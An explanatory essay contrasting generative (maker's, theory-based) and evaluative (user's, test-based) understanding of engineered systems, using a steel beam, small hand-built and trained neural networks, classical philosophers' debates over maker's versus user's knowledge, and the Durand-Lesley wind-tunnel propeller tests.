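# Knowing how to build a system and knowing how to judge it: generative and evaluative understanding of engineered systems

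## What is the difference between knowing how to build a system and knowing how to judge it?

Generative understanding and evaluative understanding are two ways of knowing an engineered system, such as a bridge, an aircraft or a computer program, and many engineers have both. Someone with generative understanding knows the principles needed to design a system, and can therefore say how it will behave, and why, before anyone builds it. Someone with evaluative understanding knows what counts as good performance, how to measure it, and what to infer from the measurements. An engineer uses generative understanding to calculate how far a planned footbridge will sag. An inspector uses evaluative understanding to load the finished bridge with sandbags, read the gauges and decide whether to open it.

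The distinction between generative and evaluative understanding is common under other names, though the two terms are not a standard pair. "Generative" here is unrelated to "generative AI", the trade name for programs that produce text and pictures. Philosophers contrast the maker's knowledge of a thing with the user's, and have long argued over which is deeper. Engineers distinguish theory from test data. Software testers distinguish white-box methods, where the tester can read the program, from black-box methods, where the tester sees only its inputs and outputs. Philosophers of science use "black box" in much the same way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) applies the term to a model whose inputs and outputs we can see without seeing why it produces those outputs.

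None of these pairs matches the others exactly. The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti, for instance, sorted what designers know into six categories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* lists: fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations and design instrumentalities. The fundamental concepts include a device's operational principle, or how it does its job. That principle and the theoretical tools belong to generative understanding, and the criteria and specifications belong to evaluative understanding. Quantitative data could belong to either, since designers use a table of steel strengths in their calculations, but the strengths were measured by testing.

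In an ordinary project, the same team, and often the same person, both designs the system and judges it, so it is easy to miss that these are different skills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of design, engineers translate a client's wishes into functional requirements (what the device must be able to do), then into design specifications (the exact physical parameters of the crucial parts), and then into a blueprint. They build and test prototypes, and they often go back to revise the specifications, sometimes even the requirements. Every requirement needs a procedure for measuring whether a design meets it.

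### A beam, calculated and tested

Take a steel beam that rests on a support at each end, with a weight hanging from its middle. Engineers call this a simply supported beam with a central load. The middle of the beam sinks by

δ = FL³ / 48EI

where F is the force of the weight, L the distance between the supports, E the stiffness of the material (Young's modulus), and I the second moment of area, a number that captures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Let F be 10 kN, about the weight of a tonne, and L be 4 m. Steel has an E of about 200 GPa, and an I of 2×10⁻⁵ m⁴ is roughly right for an I-beam twenty centimetres deep. Then FL³ is 10,000 × 64 = 640,000, and 48EI is 48 × (200×10⁹) × (2×10⁻⁵) = 192,000,000. Dividing one by the other gives 0.0033 m, or 3.3 mm.

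Now suppose a technician who has never seen the formula puts the same beam on the same supports, hangs the weight from it and measures 3.3 mm. The technician now has the same number as the engineer, but then the client asks for a span of 8 m. The engineer knows that the bend depends on the cube of L, so doubling the span multiplies it by 2³ = 8, to about 27 mm. The technician, who has tested only the 4 m beam, can't tell whether the bend will double, quadruple or do something else. A natural guess is that twice the length gives twice the bend, or 6.7 mm, which is a quarter of the true figure. The engineer can also predict the effect of changing the material (aluminium has an E of about 70 GPa, so the 4 m beam would sink 9.5 mm) and can say that a coat of paint will make no difference.

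The beam's drop grows with the cube of its span because three effects, each proportional to the span, multiply together. A longer span gives the load more leverage, so the beam curves more sharply. The curvature then adds up to a slope over a longer distance, and the slope adds up to a drop over a longer distance. A technician could test spans of 2, 4, 6 and 8 m, measure drops of roughly 0.4, 3.3, 11 and 27 mm, and notice the cubic pattern without knowing what causes it.

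The technician, however, can learn things about the actual beam that the engineer cannot get from the formula. The formula describes a straight, uniform beam that is more than about ten times as long as it is deep, bends only slightly and springs back afterwards. For such a beam, it should be accurate to within about 5 percent. Someone has to inspect and measure the real beam to find out whether it meets those conditions. If the gauge shows 5 mm where the calculation gave 3.3 mm, the steel may have corroded, the supplier may have sent a thinner section than the one on the drawing, or one of the supports may be giving way.

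The formula also contains no standard for how much sag is too much. Building codes often set the limit as a fraction of the span, such as 1/400 or 1/600, and a designer will allow very little sag in a steel frame that has to hold a glass panel, because the glass would crack. At 1/400, the 4 m beam is allowed 10 mm of sag and passes comfortably. The 8 m beam is allowed 20 mm but sags 27 mm, so it fails. That verdict takes both kinds of understanding, because it compares a prediction about an unbuilt beam with a limit chosen for the sake of the building's users.

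### What if it were different?

The beam illustrates a more general view of understanding. Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, holds that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would change if the starting conditions changed. Someone with such an explanation can therefore answer a range of questions of the form "what if things had been different?"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives an example from physics. The strength of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire is inversely proportional to the distance from the wire. A physicist can derive this from the wire's shape and Coulomb's law, the basic rule for the force between charges. The physicist can also use the law to work out what the field would be if the wire were twisted into a loop or flattened into a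 plate. The derivation rightly leaves out the wire's colour, because changing it would not change the field.

Such knowledge holds only within a certain range. The same entry gives the example of a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched so far that it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range, but fails where the effects of general relativity become important. If the beam is shortened to one metre, so that it is only five times as long as it is deep, the beam formula underestimates the bend because it leaves out shear, a kind of deformation that hardly matters in long beams but matters a good deal in short ones. Generative understanding therefore comes in degrees, and part of having it is knowing the range in which it holds.

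Evaluative understanding also lets people answer what-if questions, but of a different kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug acts in the body. A doctor who has read the trial can say what would happen if a patient like those in the trial took the drug rather than going without, but not what would happen if a chemist altered the molecule. Similarly, the technician can say what the tested beam will do under a tonne tomorrow, and with more confidence than an engineer who has never seen it. Roughly, generative understanding helps with questions about changing a design, including designs that do not exist yet, while evaluative understanding helps with questions about choosing and using existing things in conditions like those of the test.

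*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment that bears on whether good enough test results amount to understanding, or whether it also matters how a system produces them. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured falls, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt² from Newton's laws and ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right on a test and EQUATION only 76 percent, because air resistance affects real falls and the table's measurements include its effect. An imaginary Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, while a Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because of what is inside it. But when asked about a time that is not in the table, LOOK-UP has no answer, and EQUATION gives a decent one.

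Chen and colleagues do not declare a winner. On what they call a model-based account, understanding is having the right internal structure, and a score is only indirect evidence of it. On an ability-based account, understanding is performance, but this includes the ability to handle new cases, which favours EQUATION. Their subject is what machines understand, but the comparison also applies to what people understand about machines. A person who has only a list of test results is much like LOOK-UP. They may be more accurate than the theorist on the listed cases, but they cannot handle a case outside the list.

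### What a neural network is

Engineers have both theory and tests for beams, and can check each against the other. Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and today's chatbots, are the most prominent example of systems for which people have many tests but much less theory.

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, called neurons, which usually stand in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces any negative number with zero. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. (The constants count among them for most purposes.)

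A person can design a very small neural network by hand. Suppose the network should output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. One neuron adds the values of the two switches, each of which is 0 or 1, to count how many are on. A second neuron adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so it gives 1 only when both are on. The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's. With one switch on, the output is 1 − 0 = 1; with both on, it is 2 − 2 = 0; with neither on, it is 0. The person who chose these weights knows why each one is there, and can immediately tell that subtracting three times the second neuron's value instead of twice would change the output to −1 when both switches are on.

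Nobody can choose the weights of a useful image classifier this way, because there are millions of them and no one knows in advance what they should be. Researchers instead use a training recipe, which consists of an architecture (how many neurons, in what arrangement), data, an objective and a learning rule. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard case, in which the data are examples with correct answers attached, such as pictures of animals with their names. The objective is an error score, or loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The learning rule changes the weights little by little to reduce the average error on the examples.

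Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which can be shown with a network that has a single weight, w. The network multiplies its input by w, which starts at 1, and its one training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. The network answers 2, so it misses by 4 and the squared error is 16. Calculus shows that, at this weight, the squared error falls at a rate of 16 per unit increase in w. A step of one-twentieth of that rate raises w to 1.8, which changes the answer to 3.6 and cuts the squared error to 5.8. A second step raises w to 2.28 and cuts the squared error to 2.1, and the steps keep shrinking as w approaches 3. In a real network, the computer makes this calculation for all the weights together, on batch after batch of examples.

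A low error on the training examples proves little, since a network could in principle achieve it as LOOK-UP does, by storing the answers. So researchers measure the error on a test set, which is data they held out of training. If that error is low enough, they accept the network; otherwise they change some part of the recipe and train again. Chatbots are first trained with a version of the same procedure, in which the "correct answer" is the next word (or piece of a word) in a text that a person wrote.

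### Four things one may know about a network

A page of theory is enough to make the beam, explain why making it that way works, and describe what goes on inside it under load. With a neural network, someone can know one of these things without knowing the others. A person who claims to know a network may mean that they know how to run its training, why that training works, what mechanism the finished network uses to turn inputs into outputs, or how well it performs.

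Running the training is the best known of them. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the procedure as transparent: public repositories hold well-maintained code for it, and students in a first course often have to write their own version of backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how each weight affects the error. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) say that a network able to learn object recognition can be defined in under 100 lines of code. They add that a practitioner can vary this recipe and use it on new problems, whereas the finished weights would be of little use beyond their exact task to somebody who had no idea how the learning worked.

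Knowing how to make something is not enough for generative understanding. A cook can follow a bread recipe faithfully without being able to say what would happen without the salt. How much the people who train neural networks can foresee is an empirical question, and they may be able to foresee some things.

Why the training works is less clear, even to those who designed it. Stein and Raidl call this gap "learning opacity", meaning a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. Some of these phenomena surprised researchers who held the orthodox view of optimisation. In benign overfitting, a network fits its training examples perfectly, including their errors and noise, yet still does well on new data, contrary to what classical statistics would suggest. In grokking, a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones,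 then starts to get the new ones right much later in training. The gap in understanding remains even when researchers have full access to the network and can record every weight at every step.

The mechanism is the sequence of steps by which the finished network gets from a particular picture to the word "cat". Lillicrap and Kording stress that one can inspect every weight and every intermediate number, and in that sense have a complete description. Yet apart from pointing at the weights, neither they nor anyone they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog. As a demanding test of understanding, they suggest that people with a good language for describing what such networks do could use it to write a powerful image classifier or Go player directly, without training. That ability would be generative understanding in the full sense, and the person with the pencil has it for the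 two-switch network.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the tasks. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, but Lillicrap and Kording need only three rules to make play unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, despite a long tradition of instructional books. If a task has no short solution, a network that performs it well has no short description either, and a person who reads the weights will not find one. This is a conjecture about hard tasks in general, not a proof about any given network, and researchers have since recovered parts of the mechanism in some networks. Still, it explains why studying the weights more closely might not be enough.

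Knowing how well a network performs is evaluative understanding, and someone can have it without knowing how to build the network. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans and compares its results with biopsies for a year will learn a lot about its accuracy on that hospital's patients, even if the vendor never discloses any code. Someone can also train a network without learning how well it performs, because they never test it.

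Other writers have drawn similar distinctions. Doboszewski and Elder collect several and warn that they are not equivalent. According to them, Florian Boge separates how a deep network learns from what it learns, and Anders Søgaard separates why the weights have their values from why a given input leads to a given output. Stein and Raidl distinguish learning opacity from "prediction opacity", which concerns the real-world patterns that the finished network encodes. All three pairs are close to the distinction between why training works and how the trained network operates.

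This makes the common remark that "we do not understand neural networks" hard to assess. It is false if it means that nobody knows how to produce them, since thousands of students can. It is partly true if it means that we don't know why the training works, and mostly true, though less so than in 2019, if it means that we don't know the mechanism of a large network. People switch between the last two readings without noticing. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a long technical review, has a section on the lack of understanding of why deep learning worked, but illustrates it with a 2019 editorial from The Guardian that is about mechanism. The editorial argues that investigators can in theory reconstruct each step that led to a passenger jet crash, while nobody can debug a neural network like that, although "we know they work". The review then turns to a theoretical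 advance, a link between networks of infinite width and kernel machines, an older and better understood family of learning methods. This link may advance the theory of learning, but it would not help an investigator find out why a particular network misread a particular picture.

When people say "we" don't understand a system, who "we" includes depends on why the system is opaque. Doboszewski and Elder cite Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity, which are scale and complexity, the user's lack of technical training, and corporate or state secrecy. Only complexity makes a system opaque to everyone. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque to defendants because its owner keeps it private, though its documentation indicates that it is not especially complicated. Publishing the program would remove that kind of opacity, but a complex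 network remains opaque even when anyone can download its weights.

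## Does making a thing teach what using it cannot?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a thing's maker or its user knows it better. Plato and Aristotle favoured the user. Thomas Hobbes and Giambattista Vico, writing in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, favoured the maker, as do the more recent philosophers Luciano Floridi and Fred Dretske. In these arguments, the user's knowledge is mostly evaluative and the maker's is mostly generative. This correspondence is only approximate, because a user may never measure anything and a maker may only be following instructions.

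### The case for the user

In *Republic*, Plato distinguishes three arts for any object: using it, making it and imitating it. A painter can paint a bridle while knowing only how one looks. The cobbler and the smith, who make the reins and the bit, do better, but Plato credits only the horseman with real knowledge of them. Similarly, a flute player tells the flute-maker which flutes respond well in playing and what kind to make. The flute-maker obeys, and he has correct beliefs about which flutes are good only because he has to listen to the player, who knows.

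The argument's premise is that the excellence, beauty and rightness of any implement depend solely on its use. If so, knowing whether a flute is good means knowing how well it works in use, which the player finds out by playing it.

Plato's main target here is the poets, who he thinks write about generalship without understanding it, as the painter paints bridles. He brings in the maker mainly to place the poet lower still, so Floridi, in *A Defence of Constructionism*, calls the maker's demotion "collateral damage". But Plato took the same view of makers elsewhere. In the *Cratylus*, a weaver judges the shuttle that a carpenter has made, and a ship's pilot directs the making of the rudder. In the *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king tells the inventor of writing that the person who devises an art is not the one to judge what good or harm it will do. The *Euthydemus* comes nearer to a compromise.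 Plato argues that even the power to turn stones into gold would be worth nothing to people who did not know how to use gold, so they need a knowledge that combines making with using. He then remarks that harp-making and harp-playing are quite different arts and, on Floridi's reading, abandons this compromise.

Aristotle, in *Politics*, makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. He is discussing whether ordinary citizens should choose officials and hold them to account, and he has to answer the objection that only experts can judge experts. In some arts, he replies, the craftsman is neither the only judge nor the best one. The householder judges a house better than its builder, the steersman judges a tiller better than the man who made it, and the diner judges a feast better than the cook. (One older English translation credits the host instead of the diner.)

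Aristotle limits the user's advantage to arts whose products people can understand without practising the art. A family that lives in a house soon finds out that the chimney smokes and the stairs are too steep, but it doesn't find out that the foundations are too shallow until a wall cracks. So users have this advantage only in judging qualities they have had time to notice in use.

In the notes to his translation of Plato, Paul Shorey points out that the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge thought Plato had it backwards. Coleridge said that people who do things for others generally know more about those things than the people they do them for, and that a groom knows more about horses than his master. The groom did not make the horse, but he feeds it and sees it when it is lame, while the master may see it only when it is saddled.

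### The case for the maker

Hobbes made a clear early case for the maker's side in 1656, in the dedication to a book of lessons for professors of mathematics. He wrote that we can prove things about a subject when we construct it ourselves, because the proof then only draws out the consequences of what we did. Geometry is one such subject, since we draw its lines and figures. Gauthier, in *Hobbes on Demonstration and Construction*, argues that the passage matters for Hobbes's whole account of science.

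Someone who draws a circle with a pair of compasses, and knows that the legs did not slip, knows without measuring that every point on it is the same distance from the centre. If they had instead found the curve already drawn, they could measure a dozen distances from its centre and find them all equal, but the curve might still bulge between two of the measured points.

According to Hobbes, nature differs from geometry because we did not make natural bodies. We have to work back from their effects, so we can show only what their causes may be. He grouped political philosophy with geometry because we make the commonwealth ourselves. This is harder to accept, because although people made their laws and institutions, nobody drew them up the way one draws a circle. A legislator can deduce what a new tax law requires and still be wrong about how merchants will respond to it.

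Vico expressed the principle in Latin as *verum ipsum factum*, roughly "the true is the same as the made." He held that only God fully knows nature, because God made it. People can know mathematics because they made it, and in his later work Vico added that they can know their own history and institutions for the same reason. Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, notes that philosophers have drawn two different lessons from this tradition. The discouraging one is that people can know only what they make, and the encouraging one is that they do have real knowledge of what they make.

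In Floridi's example, Alice puts two spoons of sugar into Bob's coffee. Bob has to taste the coffee, or ask, to find out whether it is sweet, while Alice already knows. Both end up with the same information, but Alice, the maker, can account for it by what she did, and Bob, the observer, by what he perceived. In a parallel example, Alice moves a chess pawn, Bob watches, and Carol, in another room, only gets a message from Bob about the move. Carol has the information too, but Floridi stipulates that she has nothing to back it up with, not even Bob's reliability, so he does not count her as knowing it.

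In *A Defence of Constructionism*, Floridi turns this into a general account of knowledge. To know something, a person must be able to build it, in a broad sense that includes simulating or modelling it, and must also be able to fit the resulting information into the relations that account for it. The builder should be able to take the thing apart, improve it and answer questions about it, all for the right reasons. Floridi applies this to ideas as well as objects. His simplest case is a theorem, which a person must be able to prove, not just state, in order to know it. He wants maker's knowledge to complement user's knowledge, if not to replace it.

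Floridi's objection to Plato is partly practical. He suggests that the user's knowledge is little help when a car breaks down. An essay on the website Read the Sequences makes a similar point about a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who follows the routine as if it were magic does just as well as the shepherd until he drops in an extra pebble by accident. The shepherd would take it out, but the apprentice doesn't know that the pebbles stand for sheep, so he may spend the night waiting for a sheep that doesn't exist.

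### What Dretske claimed

In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2000, first published in 1994), Dretske begins by saying that he believes the title "in the relevant sense of all the relevant words" but does not know how to specify that sense. A person may understand a device but be unable to build it because the materials are too expensive or the police will not allow it. It is also possible to build a device without understanding it, as Dretske's son did when he assembled a television set from a kit by carefully following the manual. He understood next to nothing about electricity, and assembling the set gave him no idea how television worked.

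Dretske says that being able to build a thing is necessary but not sufficient for knowing how it works. He soon relaxes this requirement so that knowing how the thing is put together also meets it. In the wording he preferred, people who neither know how to make a thing nor know how one is made do not really understand how it works. This wording is in the longer extract in *Robot Intentionality III*, lecture notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi.

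Dretske also restricts what may go into the recipe. The ingredients must be parts that one already understands, and they must not already have the capacity that the recipe is meant to produce. A recipe for cake cannot list a cake among its ingredients. The rule matters to him because his subject is the mind. A recipe for thought does not explain what thought is if it includes somebody who already thinks, or somebody's interpretation of what the machine is doing.

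Dretske holds that knowing how a thing is made is necessary for understanding how it works, but not sufficient. A counterexample would be a person who understands how something works without knowing how one is made. Engineers who build neural networks without understanding them refute only the converse, that whoever can make a thing understands it, and Dretske had already rejected the converse because of the television kit. People who cite those engineers to prove the maker's view wrong have usually reversed the claim.

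The heart may be a better counterexample. A physiologist can understand how a heart pumps without being able to make one or knowing how an embryo grows one. Dretske could reply that the physiologist does have the blueprint: four chambers, valves that open one way, and muscle that contracts in a certain order. But "how a thing is made" can mean either how it came into existence or how its parts fit together so that it works. The heart refutes Dretske's claim in the first sense, but in the second sense the claim is very hard to refute, perhaps because knowing how the parts fit together is most of what people mean by knowing how a thing works.

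People know how a neural network was trained much better than they know how its weights work together. Physiologists, by contrast, know much more about how the body's parts work together than about the history that produced them.

### Testing the maker's claims on neural networks

Neural networks are a stronger case against the converse than the television kit. The boy did not understand his television, but he could have asked the engineers who designed the kit, whereas nobody can explain most of what a large network does. Dretske attributed cases like his son's to the assembler not knowing how the parts work. That does not apply here, since the people who train a network understand how a single neuron works and can look up every connection and weight. Larger groups of neurons may be the right parts to look at instead, but somebody would still have to find them, because the people who trained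 the network did not design them.

Dretske's rule about ingredients cannot fully explain why building these systems teaches their makers so little. It may explain some cases. The people who label pictures for an image classifier can already tell cats from dogs, and the people whose text goes into a chatbot could already write, so these recipes may be like making fudge out of fudge. But AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Its recipe has no Go player among the ingredients, and its makers still could not write down how it plays.

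Floridi's two conditions give a more mixed result. People who train networks clearly meet the first, since they can build a network and use the same recipe to build another much like it. Whether they meet the second depends on how much they must account for. They can explain why they chose a certain number of layers or stopped training when they did, but they usually can't explain why the finished network classified a particular photograph of a cat as a dog.

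Elsewhere in the same work, Floridi describes the kind of model he thinks philosophers should use to study a problem. Its maker knows every component and every rule by which the model moves from one state to the next, so she can infer its behaviour from her explanation of it. Someone with a network's weights has the components and the rules, and can calculate the output for any input. But doing so just means running the network, which gives a prediction without the explanation Floridi asks for.

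A developer who gives a network fifty layers knows it has fifty because she put them there, just as Alice in Floridi's example knows the coffee is sweetened because she added the sugar. But the developer also wants the network to recognise cats, and to find out whether it does, she has to test it on pictures she kept out of the training. This puts her in the position of Bob, who has to taste the coffee. Floridi's example leaves this problem out because he assumes that Alice succeeds in what she sets out to do. That assumption is harmless for coffee, since sweetening it hardly ever fails. A developer using a familiar method may also be confident before she tests the network, but a good part of her confidence comes from having tested earlier ones.

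Vico's principle still holds for a network whose maker designed each part. One example is the two-switch network from the previous section, whose first neuron adds the switches and whose second corrects the total when both are on. But somebody who trained a network to do the same job might get a different solution. In one such solution, one neuron takes the first switch minus the second, the other takes the second minus the first, both replace negative results with zero, and the output is their sum. This network gives 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, so it passes the same four tests.

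Then the client replaces the switches with dimmers and sets both to a half. The designer can say at once that her network will output 1, since the halves add up to 1 and the second neuron stays at zero. The trained network outputs 0, because each difference is zero. The person who trained it made it just as much as the designer made hers, but can't predict this output from having trained it. They would have to inspect the weights or run the network. Inspecting the weights takes a minute in a network with two neurons, but may not show what a network with billions of weights will do. In that case, its maker has little advantage over anyone else who has a copy.

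So for networks, Vico's principle holds only if "making" means designing each part. Near the end of his *New Science*, Vico admits that the institutions people made often turned out contrary to what they intended. Even so, he thought we can understand history because we share a human mind with the people who made it. Nobody has shown that we have a similar shortcut to understanding a trained network.

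### Does the flute player know the flute?

If the people who train a network lack much of the maker's knowledge, perhaps its users know it best, as Plato said of flute players and their flutes. That depends on whether a flute player knows the flute itself or only what he wants from it.

Scholars read Plato differently on this. Earlier in the same book, he says that a god made the ideal bed, which a carpenter copies. Fendt, in *How to play the Platonic flute*, points out that Plato mentions no divine pattern in the passages about the horseman and the flute player, where the standard seems to come from people working with the thing. Fendt also reports two other readings. Francisco Gonzalez holds that a thing's form is revealed in its use, so we know what a flute should be by playing one. Jessica Moss thinks the user's knowledge is knowledge of value.

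Suppose that a flute player knows the flute because a flute is nothing more than a thing to be played. Then a radiologist who has used a scan-reading program for years knows the program, and its developers have only correct beliefs about it, which they got from her. This is fairly plausible for a tool with one purpose, but harder to accept for a chatbot, which has no single use. A novelist and a nurse may give opposite reports on the same chatbot and both be right. Each knows how it serves one purpose, but it would be strange to say that either knows the chatbot.

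Suppose the player knows only what he wants from the flute and whether he has got it. (Plato's instrument, the aulos, was a reed pipe, but a simple modern flute illustrates the point.) A tube open at both ends sounds a note whose frequency is roughly the speed of sound divided by twice the tube's length. At 343 metres per second, a tube 39 centimetres long gives about 440 vibrations per second, the note orchestras tune to. A tube 40 centimetres long gives about 429, which is nearly half a semitone flat. The player hears that the flute is flat and sends it back to the maker, who knows that cutting off a centimetre will fix it. Together they know enough to get a good flute, though neither knows everything about it.

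On this second answer, the user of a network still has the player's half of the knowledge, but the maker's half is incomplete. If the radiologist reports that the program misreads children's scans, its developers generally can't inspect the weights and tell which to change. They can add children's scans to the data, train again, and give her the new version to try.

The second answer seems better, because Plato's premise supports only part of his conclusion. If a good flute is one that plays well, the player is well placed to judge whether a flute is good. But he may not know why it is good, or whether it will still be good next year. The maker may know that the wood was damp and that the flute will crack when it dries.

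But Floridi also argues too hastily against Plato. He finds it puzzling that a carpenter could produce a good shuttle without a solid grasp of its blueprint. Plato's flute-maker suggests how this could happen. He can make excellent flutes for a whole career by changing something when the player complains and keeping whatever the player approves. Engineers have often got machines to work in much this way before anyone had a theory of them. Training a neural network is similar, with the error score in place of the player.

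## How have engineers built working machines before a theory explained them?

Between 1916 and 1926, the engineers William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 model propellers in a small wind tunnel at Stanford University. Nobody at the time could calculate a propeller's thrust from the shape of its blades accurately enough to design an aeroplane, so designers looked it up in the test results. According to Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, the two men worked under a $4,000 contract with the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, and aircraft engineers used their catalogue for many years.

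Walter Vincenti studied these tests in *The Air-Propeller Tests of W. F. Durand and E. P. Lesley* (1979). They were his main example of parameter variation, in which an engineer changes the features of a design or its operating conditions one after another and records the performance. Vincenti argued that engineers do this by experiment to get round the lack of a usable theory. The practice was already old in 1916, since John Smeaton had measured the output of model waterwheels in the 1750s while varying the supply of water.

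### What theory could not supply

Engineers in 1916 had theories of the propeller. The simplest, which came from nineteenth-century work on ships, treats a propeller as a disc that speeds up the air or water passing through it. If an aeroplane flies at speed V, and the air has gained an extra speed v by the time it reaches the disc, then at most V/(V + v) of the engine's power can go into moving the aeroplane. With V at 30 metres per second and v at 3, the limit is 30/33, or 91 percent. The formula includes nothing about the blades, so engineers could not use it to choose between two blade designs.

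Another theory divides each propeller blade into short pieces and treats each piece as a small wing. The designer finds the force on each piece from wing tests and adds the forces up. But the propeller disturbs the air in front of it, so a piece of a spinning blade does not meet the air as a wing in a tunnel does. The designer therefore has to correct for the angle at which the air arrives, the proportions of the blade, its speed, and interference between the parts. Durand and Lesley compared such calculations with their own tests in *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*. They found that the corrections rested either on experiments or on uncertain assumptions, and called the general situation "far from satisfactory".

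### Forty-eight wooden propellers

Durand chose five features to vary in his first round of tests, reported in 1917 in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*. The most important was pitch, the distance a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air as a screw cuts through wood. He gave it three values: 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 times the diameter. He gave each of the other features two. The pitch was either the same all along the blade or varied from hub to tip, the blade was narrow or wide, its outline was nearly straight or curved and tapering, and its driving face was flat or hollowed. The combinations make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers, so for each feature Durand could compare pairs of blades that differed only in that feature.

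The models were three feet across. The laboratory shaped them by hand from sugar pine, checked the blades against templates at six distances from the hub, and finished them with shellac and varnish. An eleven-foot fan drew air through a tunnel of varnished cotton sheeting, usually at about 30 or 40 miles per hour, and the model spun where the tunnel narrowed to five and a half feet.

In each test the experimenters recorded the thrust (the forward pull), the torque (the twisting force needed to turn the shaft), the number of turns per second and the wind speed. They also measured the air's pressure, temperature and humidity to calculate its density. They measured the thrust with a balance. Torque was harder to measure on a spinning shaft, so the motor drove the propeller through a coiled spring with a disc on either side, each carrying an electrical contact. When the spring twisted, the two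 contacts no longer passed their brushes at the same moment. The operator moved one brush round until he heard clicks in a telephone receiver, which meant that the contacts were passing their brushes simultaneously again. The distance he had moved the brush gave the torque.

The pull of one model at one speed would have been of little use to someone with a different aeroplane, so Durand plotted his results against what engineers now call the advance ratio, V/(nD), where V is the speed of flight, n the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. The ratio is the distance the propeller moves forward in each turn, measured in diameters. It also fixes the angle at which the air meets the blade, because the blade tip goes round at a speed of πnD while the aeroplane moves forward at V. Two propellers with the same shape and advance ratio therefore meet the air at the same angle,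 whatever their size.

A propeller's efficiency is TV/P, where T is the thrust, V is the aeroplane's speed, and P is the power the shaft delivers. Thrust times speed is the rate at which the propeller does useful work, so efficiency is the share of the engine's power that moves the aeroplane.

No propeller was the most efficient at every advance ratio. Three of the models had the same narrow, straight, flat-faced blades and differed only in pitch. At an advance ratio of 0.4, the lowest-pitch model was 67 percent efficient, the middle one 62 percent, and the highest 59 percent. At 0.8, the highest-pitch model reached 79 percent, the middle one had fallen from its peak to 67 percent, and the lowest was past its working range. An aeroplane has a low advance ratio when climbing slowly and a high one when flying fast, so the designer had to compromise. Painter notes that the results mattered even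 more after the 1930s, when pilots could change the pitch in flight.

These efficiencies come from Durand and Lesley (1919), *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, because the original figures were slightly wrong. During the second round of tests, Lesley found that the friction in the apparatus drifted a little with time. He retested all the earlier models and found that the best efficiency of some had been off by 1 to 3 percent, which was enough to reverse one of the design rules. In 1917, Durand had concluded that blades with the same pitch along their whole length were generally a little more efficient than blades whose pitch varied. In the new figures the opposite was true, with few exceptions. Since no theory was good enough to check the rule against, only better measurement could reveal the mistake.

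### How a model can stand in for an aeroplane

To use these results, a designer had to scale them up from a three-foot model to a propeller more than twice as large, on an aeroplane flying faster than the wind in the tunnel. Durand works through an example with an eight-foot propeller shaped like his model No. 1, turning 1,200 times a minute on an aeroplane flying at 72 miles per hour at an altitude of 3,000 feet. That is 105.6 feet per second and 20 turns per second, so the advance ratio is 105.6/(20 × 8) = 0.66.

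At a given advance ratio, Durand assumed that

T = CρV²D²

where ρ is the density of the air and C a number that depends on the shape of the propeller. The reason for the squares is that the amount of air the propeller meets each second grows with ρ, with D² and with V, while the extra speed it gives to that air also grows with V. At 0.66, the tests on model No. 1 give a C of 0.00685 in pounds, feet and seconds. The air at 3,000 feet weighs 0.071 pounds per cubic foot, so the thrust is 0.00685 × 0.071 × 105.6² × 8², or 347 pounds. The same method gives the torque, and from it a power of about 90 horsepower. The efficiency is 74 percent.

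The model never needed to pull anything close to 347 pounds. In a 40-mile-per-hour wind, it reaches an advance ratio of 0.66 at about 1,780 turns a minute. The formula then gives a thrust of about 16 pounds in air at ground level. The aeroplane flies 1.8 times as fast, which multiplies the thrust by 3.2. Its propeller has 2.7 times the diameter, which multiplies the thrust by a further 7.1, and the thinner air reduces it by about 5 percent.

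Durand did not assume that thrust follows this formula, since whether it does is a question of physics. He listed about fifteen things that might affect a propeller, including the roughness and stiffness of the blades, the air's viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and the speed of sound. If the model has exactly the same shape as the original, a single length such as the diameter can represent all the dimensions. The remaining quantities can affect the result only in combinations that have no units, because the thrust cannot depend on whether lengths are measured in feet or metres. The advance ratio is one such combination. If every combination has the same value for the model and the full-sized propeller, C is the same too.

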